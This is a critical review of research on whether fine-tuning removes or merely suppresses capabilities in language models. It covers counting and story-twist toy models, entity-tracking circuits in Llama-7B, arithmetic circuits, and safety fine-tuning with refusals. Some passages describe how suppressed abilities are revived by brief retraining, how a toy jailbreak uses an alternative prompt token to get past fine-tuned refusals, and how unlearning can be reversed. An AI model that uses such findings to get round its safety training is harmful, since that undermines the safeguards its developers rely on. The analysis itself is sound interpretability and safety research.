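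The coincidence probably helps the old count survive, because a model that answers by adding 1 to the number of a's has to keep counting the a's. Consistent with this, probe accuracy on a's rose as the coincidence became more common in the fine-tuning data. The counting task therefore tests persistence under favourable conditions, since the new behaviour depends on the old one. Training a chatbot to refuse requests about explosives is different, because refusing requires some recognition of the topic but no working knowledge of the chemistry.

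### Reviving it with more training

To test revival, Jain and colleagues reverse fine-tuned the models that had learned to count b's. As in the compiled experiment, the control was a model that could already count b's and then had to learn to count a's.

Models with a strongly relevant capability counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a weakly relevant capability took about 3,000, and the control took about 4,500. A strongly relevant capability therefore cut the number of steps by at least three quarters, but a weakly relevant one, the case in which wrappers are supposed to form, cut it by only about a third. According to Jain and colleagues, the model in the strongly relevant case essentially amplifies a capability it already has, which is a different explanation from a wrapper.

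The number of steps alone is not enough to compare the models, because the learning rates differ. The control reached perfect accuracy only at the medium rate, whereas the fine-tuned models could also recover at the small one, where each update moves the weights about a tenth as far. The old capability may therefore have given the weakly relevant models a bigger advantage, measured by how far the weights had to move, than the step counts of 3,000 and 4,500 suggest. Plotting accuracy against distance moved in weight space for all the models would have shown whether it did.

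A set of runs that started from models fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴, the largest learning rate, is more favourable to the revival claim. The ability to count a's still came back when these models were trained further at a smaller learning rate. Among weakly relevant models, it came back sooner when the fine-tuning data had contained the coincidence, as one would expect if those models had kept counting a's and only adjusted the result.

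### Mixed data, wrong answers and other prompts

Developers often mix some of the original training data into fine-tuning to limit forgetting. Jain and colleagues tried mixtures containing 50%, 10% and 0.1% pretraining data, and the models learned to count b's about equally well with each. In weakly relevant models, accuracy on a's fell further when the mixture contained less of the old data. They report that the probes again supported the persistence of the underlying capability, which suggests that mixing in old data mainly protected the behaviour.

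In a harsher test, models were trained to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reversing this training took about as few steps as reversing ordinary fine-tuning, and fewer than training from scratch or training a model that had only learned to count b's. The probes could still recover the number of a's, except, again, in weakly relevant models fine-tuned at the medium rate.

This experiment is closer to safety training than the main one, because the training penalizes the old answer. However, the penalty applies only to the model's output, so the model can keep counting the a's internally. The wrong answer is also an orderly count, which the model can learn to substitute. Penalizing the internal count directly would be a stronger test of whether training can remove it.

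They also built a small imitation of a jailbreak. During pretraining, any of three tokens could be used to request a count. One appeared with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's when prompted with the first token. After that, the model failed to count a's when prompted with the first token, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough examples about b. Probes found the number of a's in the middle layers even when the prompt used the first token.

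In this case, fine-tuning changed the response to one form of the question but not to the others. The setup makes this easy because two of the tokens had only ever meant "count a's" and fine-tuning did not involve them. Real prompts share words and meanings, so training on one phrasing will usually affect responses to others to some degree.

### Stories without plot twists

The second kind of model has 91 million parameters, 12 layers and an architecture similar to Meta's Llama 2. Jain and colleagues pretrained it for 30,000 steps on TinyStories-Instruct, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists some of its features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. The model could write coherent stories of several paragraphs that followed these instructions.

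Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model in three ways to stop it from writing twists. Filtering removed every story with a twist from the data. "Mix and match" also relabelled another feature, foreshadowing, as a twist, so that the model responded to a request for a twist with foreshadowing instead. Randomization added requests for a twist to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on stories that all contained twists.

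The control model had seen no twists in pretraining and learned to write them from the same stories. A GPT-3.5 model, fine-tuned to recognize twists with 92% accuracy, classified the generated stories. The table shows the percentage that had a twist at different points in this revival training.

| Fine-tuning to remove twists | Learning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
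| Filtering | Medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization | Medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering, mix and match | Medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering | Small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Filtering and randomization | Small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Filtering, mix and match | Small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| None (no twists in pretraining) | n/a | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Every fine-tuned model was ahead of the control at 30 and 300 steps. But several had an obvious head start, because they were still writing twists before revival began, while the control had never seen any. The two models trained by filtering alone wrote twists 44% and 69% of the time, and the one trained by mix and match at the small rate wrote them 50% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' statement that the scores for most methods drop close to 0.

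Filtering unsurprisingly worked badly. Removing stories with twists stops the model from practising them, but it doesn't teach the model what to do when a prompt asks for one, so the old response to the request largely survives.

Randomization is the only method that brought the rate down to the control's 12%, so its two rows give the fairest comparison with the control. After 30 steps, the rates in those rows were 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

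How reliable these differences are depends on the number of stories, which Jain and colleagues do not give. In their appendix on the experiment, they say only that they generated stories from several prompts. They may have used 16 stories per entry, since 27 of the 28 percentages in the table, all but the 82%, are rounded multiples of 1/16. In that case, 12% would be two stories.

If so, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is about 12.5 points. The randomized models' lead after 30 steps is four stories out of 16 at the medium rate and two at the small rate, which could easily be chance. Even the largest gap between a randomized model and the control, 81% against 44% after 300 steps, would have a p-value of about 0.07 in Fisher's exact test. The drop from 88% to 50% and back to 75% in one of the other rows also looks like noise. A classifier that is wrong 8% of the time adds a little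 more noise, and could account for much of the 12% at the start.

The training loss is better evidence because it averages over every token of many stories. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, and reached a level the control never matched. This supports revival, although the result also includes models that had only partly lost the ability.

Jain and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the activations at the end of a story whether it contained a twist. This time they had a floor as well as a ceiling for comparison, because they could probe the model that had never seen twists. The fine-tuned models stayed close to the ceiling, with a somewhat larger drop at the higher learning rate, and the probes for other features barely changed. The information needed to recognize a twist had therefore survived fine-tuning. Writing a twist also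 requires setting up an expectation and then breaking it, which the probes did not test.

### What the learning rate decides

Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning with a sufficiently small learning rate. This makes part of the claim nearly true by definition, because a small enough rate leaves any network almost unchanged. The interesting cases are those where the model learns the new task properly and still keeps the old capability.

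Their appendix tables show where this happens. The next table gives accuracy on the old letter, a, after 10,000 steps of training on b without the coincidence, for two tasks: counting a letter and locating its sixth occurrence.

| Learning rate | Share of b in pretraining | Old counting task (%) | Old locating task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 29.0 | 80.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 100 | 99.6 |
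| 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 92.6 | 0.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 | 14.7 | 4.5 |

The 80.4% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because that model had reached only 23% on the new task. With a share of 0.3, the old behaviour survives almost intact at 10⁻⁵ and mostly disappears at 10⁻⁴. The odd 92.6% entry suggests that individual runs vary a good deal.

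These figures cover only behaviour, but some of the internal evidence also weakens at higher learning rates. In weakly relevant models fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶, pruning revived the old count regardless of the share of coincidental strings. At 10⁻⁴, it did so only when all the training strings were coincidental. Probe accuracy on the old count also fell at 10⁻⁴, especially in weakly relevant models, but reverse fine-tuning still worked. The localization claim is therefore more sensitive to the learning rate than the revival claim.

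The learning rate also matters in much larger models. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to use software tools. Lowering the learning rate and the batch size reduced performance on the new task by about 1 percentage point but preserved 9.3 points more on a set of older abilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found settings for supervised fine-tuning that matched the gain from a reinforcement learning method and caused essentially no forgetting.

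Joshi and colleagues therefore attribute much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in preserving old abilities to the supervised fine-tuning settings used in earlier comparisons. If they are right, the toy results, which all come from supervised training, may be more relevant to RLHF on this point than they seem. But they measured test scores, which don't show whether an ability was lost or only suppressed.

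Revival experiments can separate the two. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B to forget selected data in 100 successive rounds. They used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that data. Accuracy on the data started at 78.9%. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it fell to 9.1%, and brief retraining on the same data brought it back to 80.0%. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it fell to about 0% and recovered only to 2.1%.

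So a sixfold increase in the learning rate turned a reversible loss into an apparently permanent one. Accuracy on data that the model was supposed to keep also fell to 0% and stayed near 2% after retraining, so the procedure had damaged the model generally rather than making a clean deletion. After only 6 rounds at the higher rate, accuracy was down to 36.3%, and retraining brought it back to 70.5%. A learning rate therefore can't be judged safe on its own, because the damage also grows with the amount of training.

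In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on a grammar in which every symbol has several alternative expansions, or synonyms. In one set of runs, each symbol had six expansions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of them. The models quickly stopped writing the missing expansions. But when one of these appeared in a prompt, the models still represented it almost the same way as its surviving synonyms and used it to predict what came next.

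This internal knowledge did eventually erode, but only after orders of magnitude more steps. With a learning rate of η, suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, while losing the representation took time proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights move. Suppression follows a consistent gradient, so after t steps the weights have moved about ηt in the useful direction. Once the behaviour has changed, mostly random noise remains, and a random walk covers only about η√t. Moving a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps during suppression and (d/η)² steps afterwards.

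A tenfold cut in the learning rate then makes suppression ten times slower and erosion a hundred times slower. If the same scaling held in the counting experiment, 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ would erode an unused representation as much as 100 million steps at 10⁻⁶. This would explain why the evidence for wrappers looks so clear at the small rate. It would also mean that the representation would still be lost at that rate if training ran long enough.

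Some evidence favours persistence more than the restriction by Jain and colleagues suggests. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at their pretraining learning rate, 10⁻⁴, and still found a long period in which the behaviour had disappeared but the representation remained. They saw the same pattern in a transformer pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one. In both cases, however, fine-tuning only narrowed the data and taught no new task that might have competed for the same weights.

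Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, made the erosion happen sooner. Explicitly pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. The KL penalty in RLHF acts on the model's output probabilities rather than its weights. Weights can drift without changing the outputs, so a representation that the model no longer uses in its answers could erode without increasing the penalty.

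## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and the arithmetic studies that disagree

The experimenters chose which abilities the small models in the counting and story experiments would learn. A language model trained on ordinary text picks up abilities that nobody planned, so researchers have to find the mechanism behind an ability before they can see what fine-tuning does to it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) did this for entity tracking in Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and concluded that fine-tuning keeps the old mechanism and makes it work better. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied arithmetic and concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by changing the connections between components.

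### Seven boxes and four models

Entity tracking means keeping hold of facts about things that a text mentioned earlier. Prakash and colleagues adapted a test that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. A shortened prompt looks like this:

"The key is in Box R, the lamp is in Box C, the coin is in Box T. Box C contains the"

The correct next word is "lamp". The real prompts list seven boxes labeled with random letters, so picking an object at random gives 14% accuracy. Nothing moves between boxes, and every object is a single token. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding an identical stretch of text and copying what came next.

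The study compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B is fine-tuned on conversations that users shared online. Goat-7B is fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on Goat's data without LoRA. Although Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than the box task, their accuracy on that task was 82%, compared with Llama's 66%.

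### From the box label to the object

To find the attention heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary activation patching tests everything a component does. Path patching replaces activations only along one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver, with activations from a prompt that has random labels, objects and question. The score of a route is

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

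where p is the probability of the correct answer. If corrupting a route cuts the probability of "lamp" from 0.60 to 0.15, the route scores −0.75.

They started at the output and worked backward. They took the heads with the most negative scores for their direct effect on the answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on. This gave four groups. In the order in which information flows through them, they are:

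1. Structure readers work at the "C" in the list. They attend mostly to their own clause, "the lamp is in Box C".
2. Position detectors work at the "C" in the question. They take information from the "C" in the list and represent where its clause came, in this case second.
3. Position transmitters work at the last word, "the", and bring the position there.
4. Value fetchers also work at the last word. They use the position to attend to "lamp" and copy it to the output.

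To check that the model passes along a position instead of the label or the object, the researchers ran a second prompt with other boxes and objects and a question about, for example, the third box. They copied the activations of position-carrying heads from that run into the original one. The model then tended to answer "coin", the third object in the original list, although that wasn't the correct answer to either prompt. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because none of these tests produced a clear effect in them and they are named for what they attend to.

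Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cut-off. Prakash and colleagues kept 90 and then pruned those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 of Llama's 1,024 heads (a head that works at two positions counts twice). This circuit is still incomplete. Removing all 40 value fetchers reduced accuracy to 19% in the full model but to zero in the circuit, so the full model has other heads that can partly take over.

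### The same 72 heads after fine-tuning

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, then compared accuracy on 500 prompts with the full model's. They used the same 72 heads for the fine-tuned models, without searching for a new circuit.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
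|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads with the same size and positions scored almost zero in every model, so these heads clearly still matter after fine-tuning.

A faithfulness of 0.89 is less informative about the improvement, because most of it reflects accuracy that Llama already had. Fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points over Llama's. The 72 heads alone improved by 7 points, and the remaining 9 depend on other heads. The test also leaves every MLP in place, because the researchers wanted to know how information moves between words. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in each layer of Llama, and fine-tuning could have changed them a lot without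 altering this circuit.

Prakash and colleagues also searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat and FLoat. They found 175 heads in each, including 54 of Llama's 72 in the same groups, and concluded that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. But they had set the starting number of heads by hand, at 90 for Llama and 200 for the other two. Pruning removed 20% of Llama's heads and 12.5% of the others', so much of the difference in circuit size existed before pruning.

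An appendix result gives another reason to doubt that fine-tuning recruited all the extra heads. When the researchers ran Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, accuracy rose to 77%, from 66% for the full model. Silencing those other heads produced 11 of the 16 points that arithmetic training had added, without any training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads work against the right answer. FLoat's 175 heads gave Llama only 69%, so the result depends heavily on which heads one keeps. Still, it suggests that Llama could already track boxes better than its answers showed, in which case part of the gain from fine-tuning was elicitation.

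They also report that each group does the same job in all four models, and that the value fetchers do it better after fine-tuning. The lists of heads are a bit less consistent across models. Five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters, but only one of those five is among FLoat's. Goat and FLoat were trained on the same data, so this may reflect noise in sorting the heads more than a real change of role.

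### Copying activations from one model to another

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama and Goat the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama to Goat's accuracy, and patching the position transmitters also helped considerably. Patching from FLoat gave similar results.

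The fact that this works is good evidence that the old representations persist. If fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information, Llama's later layers would have received signals they couldn't use.

The value-fetcher result is weaker evidence than the position-transmitter result about where the improvement occurred. The value fetchers come last and output the retrieved object, so copying their output from Goat into Llama also brings over the effects of every earlier improvement in Goat, including any in its MLPs. When the position transmitters' output is copied, Llama's own value fetchers still have to use the position they receive, and they evidently do better with Goat's version of it.

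These results fit the amplification account of fine-tuning better than the wrapper account. Llama already had what Jain and colleagues call a strongly relevant capability, and training made it more reliable. No training suppressed the ability, so there was nothing to revive. The results provide little evidence about the kind of model most people use. Vicuna is the only one trained to be an assistant, and it answered about five more prompts out of 500 than Llama did, which leaves practically no improvement to explain. None of the models went through RLHF. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and that more of both are needed to learn whether the pattern is typical.

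### Longer lists and other mechanisms

Position may also be only part of how these models track boxes. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They describe the earlier evidence for a positional mechanism in seven-item lists, including that of Prakash and colleagues, as low in faithfulness. They also found two other mechanisms. Given "Ann loves pie" and a question about who loves pie, a model can use a lexical mechanism, which looks up the item stored with "pie", or a reflexive mechanism, which retrieves a pointer to "Ann" and then follows it to that word.

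They built pairs of prompts for which the three mechanisms would give different answers, and copied activations from one prompt to the other. In lists of 20 items, position controlled the answer for items at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

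In the box task, the object comes before its label. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model can't store the label at the object's position and look it up there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that models rely on the pointer in such cases. Prakash and colleagues could easily have missed the pointer. They tested for the object, the label and the position, but the expected answer in the object test was a word missing from the original prompt, so a pointer to it would have had nothing to retrieve there.

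So the finding that fine-tuning preserved "the mechanism" applies only to the positional part. Fine-tuning could have changed a pointer unnoticed, though there is no sign that it did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found much the same mixture in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but they did not compare any model with its base version.

### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies made continuity likely by choosing tasks that the pretrained model could already do, or by fine-tuning on general data. They trained models directly on five kinds of arithmetic and tested them on held-out problems of the same kinds. Most of the experiments use Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The LoRA column is for the smallest LoRA setup they tried, which trains 0.11% as many parameters as the model has.

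| Task | Before | Smallest LoRA | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9 | 94.4 | 96.8 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9 | 55.6 | 63.6 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 90.0 | 95.8 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| Values of a linear function | 32.0 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

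Pythia performed poorly on these tasks but had some ability. Training was also short. Most tasks had about 4,000 training problems or fewer, each used two to four times, which amounts to at most about 500 updates at the stated batch size. Such quick progress suggests that pretraining had supplied much of what the model needed. Some of the early failures may have been errors in answer format rather than calculation. Scores for the base model with several solved examples in its prompt would have helped distinguish the two.

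The LoRA results show that a change can be small without being localized. Training about a thousandth as many parameters produced most of the gain on nearly every task, but those parameters were spread over the whole depth of the model.

Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the original model and from each of ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. The circuits' connections changed two to three times as fast as their components (attention heads and MLPs), and both changed less as training went on. Connections changed mostly in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar when they trained all the weights or used two other light fine-tuning methods. It also appeared in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, though they tested those models only on addition and subtraction. The largest model had the highest rates of change, which hints that circuits change more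 in larger models, but three models from different families are too few to confirm this.

### How to score a connection

Components communicate through the shared residual stream rather than through separate pairwise links, so a "connection" is the contribution one component makes to another's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in the smallest GPT-2, too many to test one by one in models of any size. They developed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method Wang and colleagues use, to estimate every connection's effect at once.

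It compares two inputs, such as 12 + 7 and 12 − 7. For each connection, it takes the difference between the sender's outputs, z′ − z, and multiplies it by the gradient of the loss at the receiver's input:

score = | (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇Lₖ |.

This approximates how much the loss would change if the connection carried the signal from the other input. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when a larger change would affect the loss, so the method averages the gradient over m blends of the two inputs. Wang and colleagues use m = 5.

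The choice of inputs limits which components appear in the circuit. For addition and subtraction, the two inputs in a pair differ only in the operation. A head that just reads the number 12 gives the same output for both, so its outgoing connections score zero, even though the model couldn't do the calculation without it.

The gradient also depends on everything between the receiver and the output. If fine-tuning changes a late layer, scores in the middle of the model can change even though the middle layers are unchanged. A small wrapper near the output could therefore look like extensive rewiring in earlier layers. The scores measure how much each connection matters, and don't show which weights training altered.

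### Does the method exaggerate the change?

Wang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring 5% of connections. A connection that moves from just below the cut-off to just above it counts as new, however little its score changed. The cut-off affects connections much more than components. Under the counting rule that Hanna and colleagues apply to GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B has roughly 230,000 connections among about 410 components, so a 5% circuit contains some 11,600 connections, an average of more than 50 per component. A component stays in the circuit until all its connections have fallen below the cut-off, so connections would probably change faster than components even if fine-tuning changed the scores only slightly. A two- to threefold difference is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning works specifically through connections.

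The rate of change has a different problem, which is that it measures turnover between checkpoints rather than the difference between the first circuit and the last. Wang and colleagues count the connections that enter or leave the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divide by the number in the original circuit, and average over all the steps, which keeps the result from growing with the number of checkpoints. If the rate is 10% per step over ten steps, the final circuit could be identical to the original, because the same borderline connections kept leaving and returning. If different connections changed each time, the two circuits could differ by as much as 100% of the original's size, counting additions and removals together. Their diagrams comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning are more relevant here than the rate.

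Circuits found with this method also vary without any training. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the test examples for three small models and extracted a new circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in at least one of them, so circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. This shows that the selected connections can change easily, but it isn't a direct baseline for Wang and colleagues, who studied other tasks and much larger circuits, and presumably used the same test problems at every checkpoint. They did measure how their circuits changed when they altered the test problems, but they used the results to argue that the circuits are stable and did not compare these changes with those during fine-tuning.

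The form of the question can matter even more than the sample. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a grammar task in GPT-2 and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. A circuit that appears new after fine-tuning could therefore be one the model already used for differently worded questions.

Some of the measured change is probably real. Wang and colleagues used these measurements to design a version of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this version scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked the five layers at random. Both figures are averages over five runs. The favoured layers also had higher learning rates on most tasks, and it isn't clear whether the randomly chosen ones did, so learning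 rates may explain some of the difference. The result still suggests that the measurements help identify layers where training improves performance.

### Can both studies be right?

The two studies' conclusions disagree more than their data do. Fine-tuning can keep a set of heads but change how strongly they affect one another. Prakash and colleagues wouldn't see this change because they keep or remove whole heads. This kind of test can also inflate a circuit's score. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components than when they kept only the selected connections.

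Their main finding counts against the opposite conclusion, that different connections mean a different mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the size Wang and colleagues used, and varied only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To find out whether the mechanism differs, one has to run each circuit in the other condition, as Prakash and colleagues did by testing Llama's heads in Goat. Wang and colleagues report how well each circuit reproduces the checkpoint it came from, but not whether Pythia's original connections can still do arithmetic in the fine-tuned model.

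How much the components appear to change also depends on the summary statistic. Prakash and colleagues emphasize that most of Llama's heads recur in Goat, but the 54 shared heads are only 28% of the heads that appear in either circuit, which suggests a large change. Wang and colleagues describe their own components as very similar before and after fine-tuning. On components alone, Prakash and colleagues therefore found the larger change, even though they argue for continuity, but the 28% is hard to interpret because the starting numbers were hand-picked.

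Whether the base model could already do the task probably also matters. Llama answered 66% of the box questions correctly, so training had a working mechanism to improve. Pythia started between 10% and 47%, which left more room for new computation. Comparing these studies can't isolate this factor, because Pythia was trained on the tasks it was tested on, while Goat was never trained on boxes. The addition tasks would allow a better comparison, because they differ mainly in the size of the numbers, and Pythia's initial accuracy on them falls from 46.9% to 9.9%. If low initial accuracy leads to more new computation, the circuits should change more as the numbers grow. Wang and colleagues plot the rates for all the number ranges but don't test this.

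The same distinction applies to post-training. Evidence that Llama kept its box-tracking heads is a weak basis for predicting the effects of training on mathematics problems that a base model rarely solves.

### Similar activations, different features

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations also depends on the unit of measurement. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra compares Gemma 3 1B before and after further training on each of four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers examined. When a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model broke those activations down into features, the similarity was as low as 0.56, in layer 22 of 26 after training on logical inference.

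These numbers are compatible. At a cosine of 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is about 28% as long as either of them. Activations in a language model also tend to share a large common component, which keeps their cosine high even when the rest changes. The autoencoder can magnify small changes because it sets a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 turns the feature off. The 5% cut-off for connections has much the same problem.

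The paper treats any change in the features as a real change in the model because the autoencoder stays fixed, but an autoencoder fitted to the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less well. The paper reports no control that adds random noise to the original activations, matched in size to the change from fine-tuning, to show how far feature similarity falls without any learning. It also provides little evidence about how features change when a base model becomes an assistant, because this version of Gemma had already been instruction-tuned. All the further training was supervised, so the paper doesn't test how reinforcement learning affects features.

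One result fits the idea of a thin change better. Depending on the task, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in how the activations had shifted in layer 7, but only 17% to 33% in layer 22. The change was therefore simpler early in the model, whereas Jain and colleagues found their wrappers in the second half.

Chopra also claims that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most, citing 30 features that switched on or off in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. These counts come largely from the procedure. For each direction of change that affected unusually many features, Chopra listed the ten features that switched most often. The underlying difference is that safety training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, in a single training run.

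## Safety fine-tuning in a grammar model and in Llama chat models

The counting experiments and the study of entity tracking in Llama-7B differed in task, training and measurement, so it is hard to tell from them whether a toy result transfers. Jain and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2024 paper on safety training. They trained a small grammar model to refuse some inputs, examined how its weights and activations changed, and took several of the same measurements on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The comparison includes RLHF because Meta used it, along with supervised fine-tuning, to train the chat version of Llama 2.

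### Unsafe by combination

Jain and colleagues treat a request as a task plus the thing the task applies to, and use the combination to determine whether the request is unsafe. For example, "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are harmless, though each shares a word with it.

In the toy version, each input contains a string of 15 to 25 symbols from an artificial grammar and names two tasks to apply to it. Each task is a substitution cipher that gives every symbol its own replacement. If the first task turns p into q and the second turns q into r, the model has to write r wherever the string has p.

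Strings come in two kinds, depending on which branches of the grammar generated them. Of the ten tasks in the safety training, two are unsafe with both kinds of string and two are safe with both. The other six are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other, so whether an input is safe often depends on the string as well as the tasks.

If both tasks are unsafe for the string, the model should refuse by writing the same "null" token at every output position. The researchers chose a single token because chat models refuse in a few stock phrases. But the null token is simpler than any real refusal because it doesn't depend on the request.

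The network is the same size as the one trained to count letters in grammar strings. It learned the grammar and the ciphers over 100,000 steps, starting from a learning rate of 10⁻³. Safety training then ran for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ ("medium") or 10⁻⁵ ("small").

### Three ways to teach a refusal

All three training methods use a preferred output y⁺, which is the null token for an unsafe input and the correct answer for a safe one. Two of the methods also use a rejected output y⁻, which is the correct answer for an unsafe input and the null token for a safe one.

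Supervised safety fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary prediction loss ℓ(y⁺). Unlearning minimizes ℓ(y⁺) − γ · ℓ(y⁻), so it also pushes the model away from the answer it used to give. The third method, a version of DPO, puts a weight β on the preferred output and a separate weight γ on the rejected one. Jain and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.01 or 0.002, so the rejected output gets a tenth or a fiftieth of the preferred output's weight. This makes the method closer to supervised training than standard DPO, which weights the two outputs equally.

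None of the three methods is RLHF. The table shows the results as a percentage of output tokens.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe inputs: correct answer | Unsafe inputs: null token | Unsafe inputs: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| Supervised | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 |
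| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 |

The last two columns presumably come from different conditions, since a model that always writes the null token can't also give the old answer 72.8% of the time. The last column presumably measures whether the model predicts each token of the old answer when given the earlier ones. If so, the supervised model could still compute much of what it had learned to refuse, which supports persistence. The 5% after unlearning is harder to interpret, because training may have destroyed the ability or only suppressed it more thoroughly.

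### From a weight change to two clusters

Jain and colleagues concentrate on the MLPs in the last two blocks. Let W be an MLP's first weight matrix before safety training and W + ΔW the same matrix afterwards. For an incoming activation a, the new output is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa,

which is the old output plus a correction. The researchers then ask which activations get a sizeable correction, and in what direction it points.

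A singular value decomposition splits the weight change ΔW into pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For an input a, each piece adds σ(v·a)u to the output. For a few of the strongest pieces, σ(v·a) was large on unsafe inputs but close to zero on safe ones, so ΔW changes the outputs for safe inputs very little.

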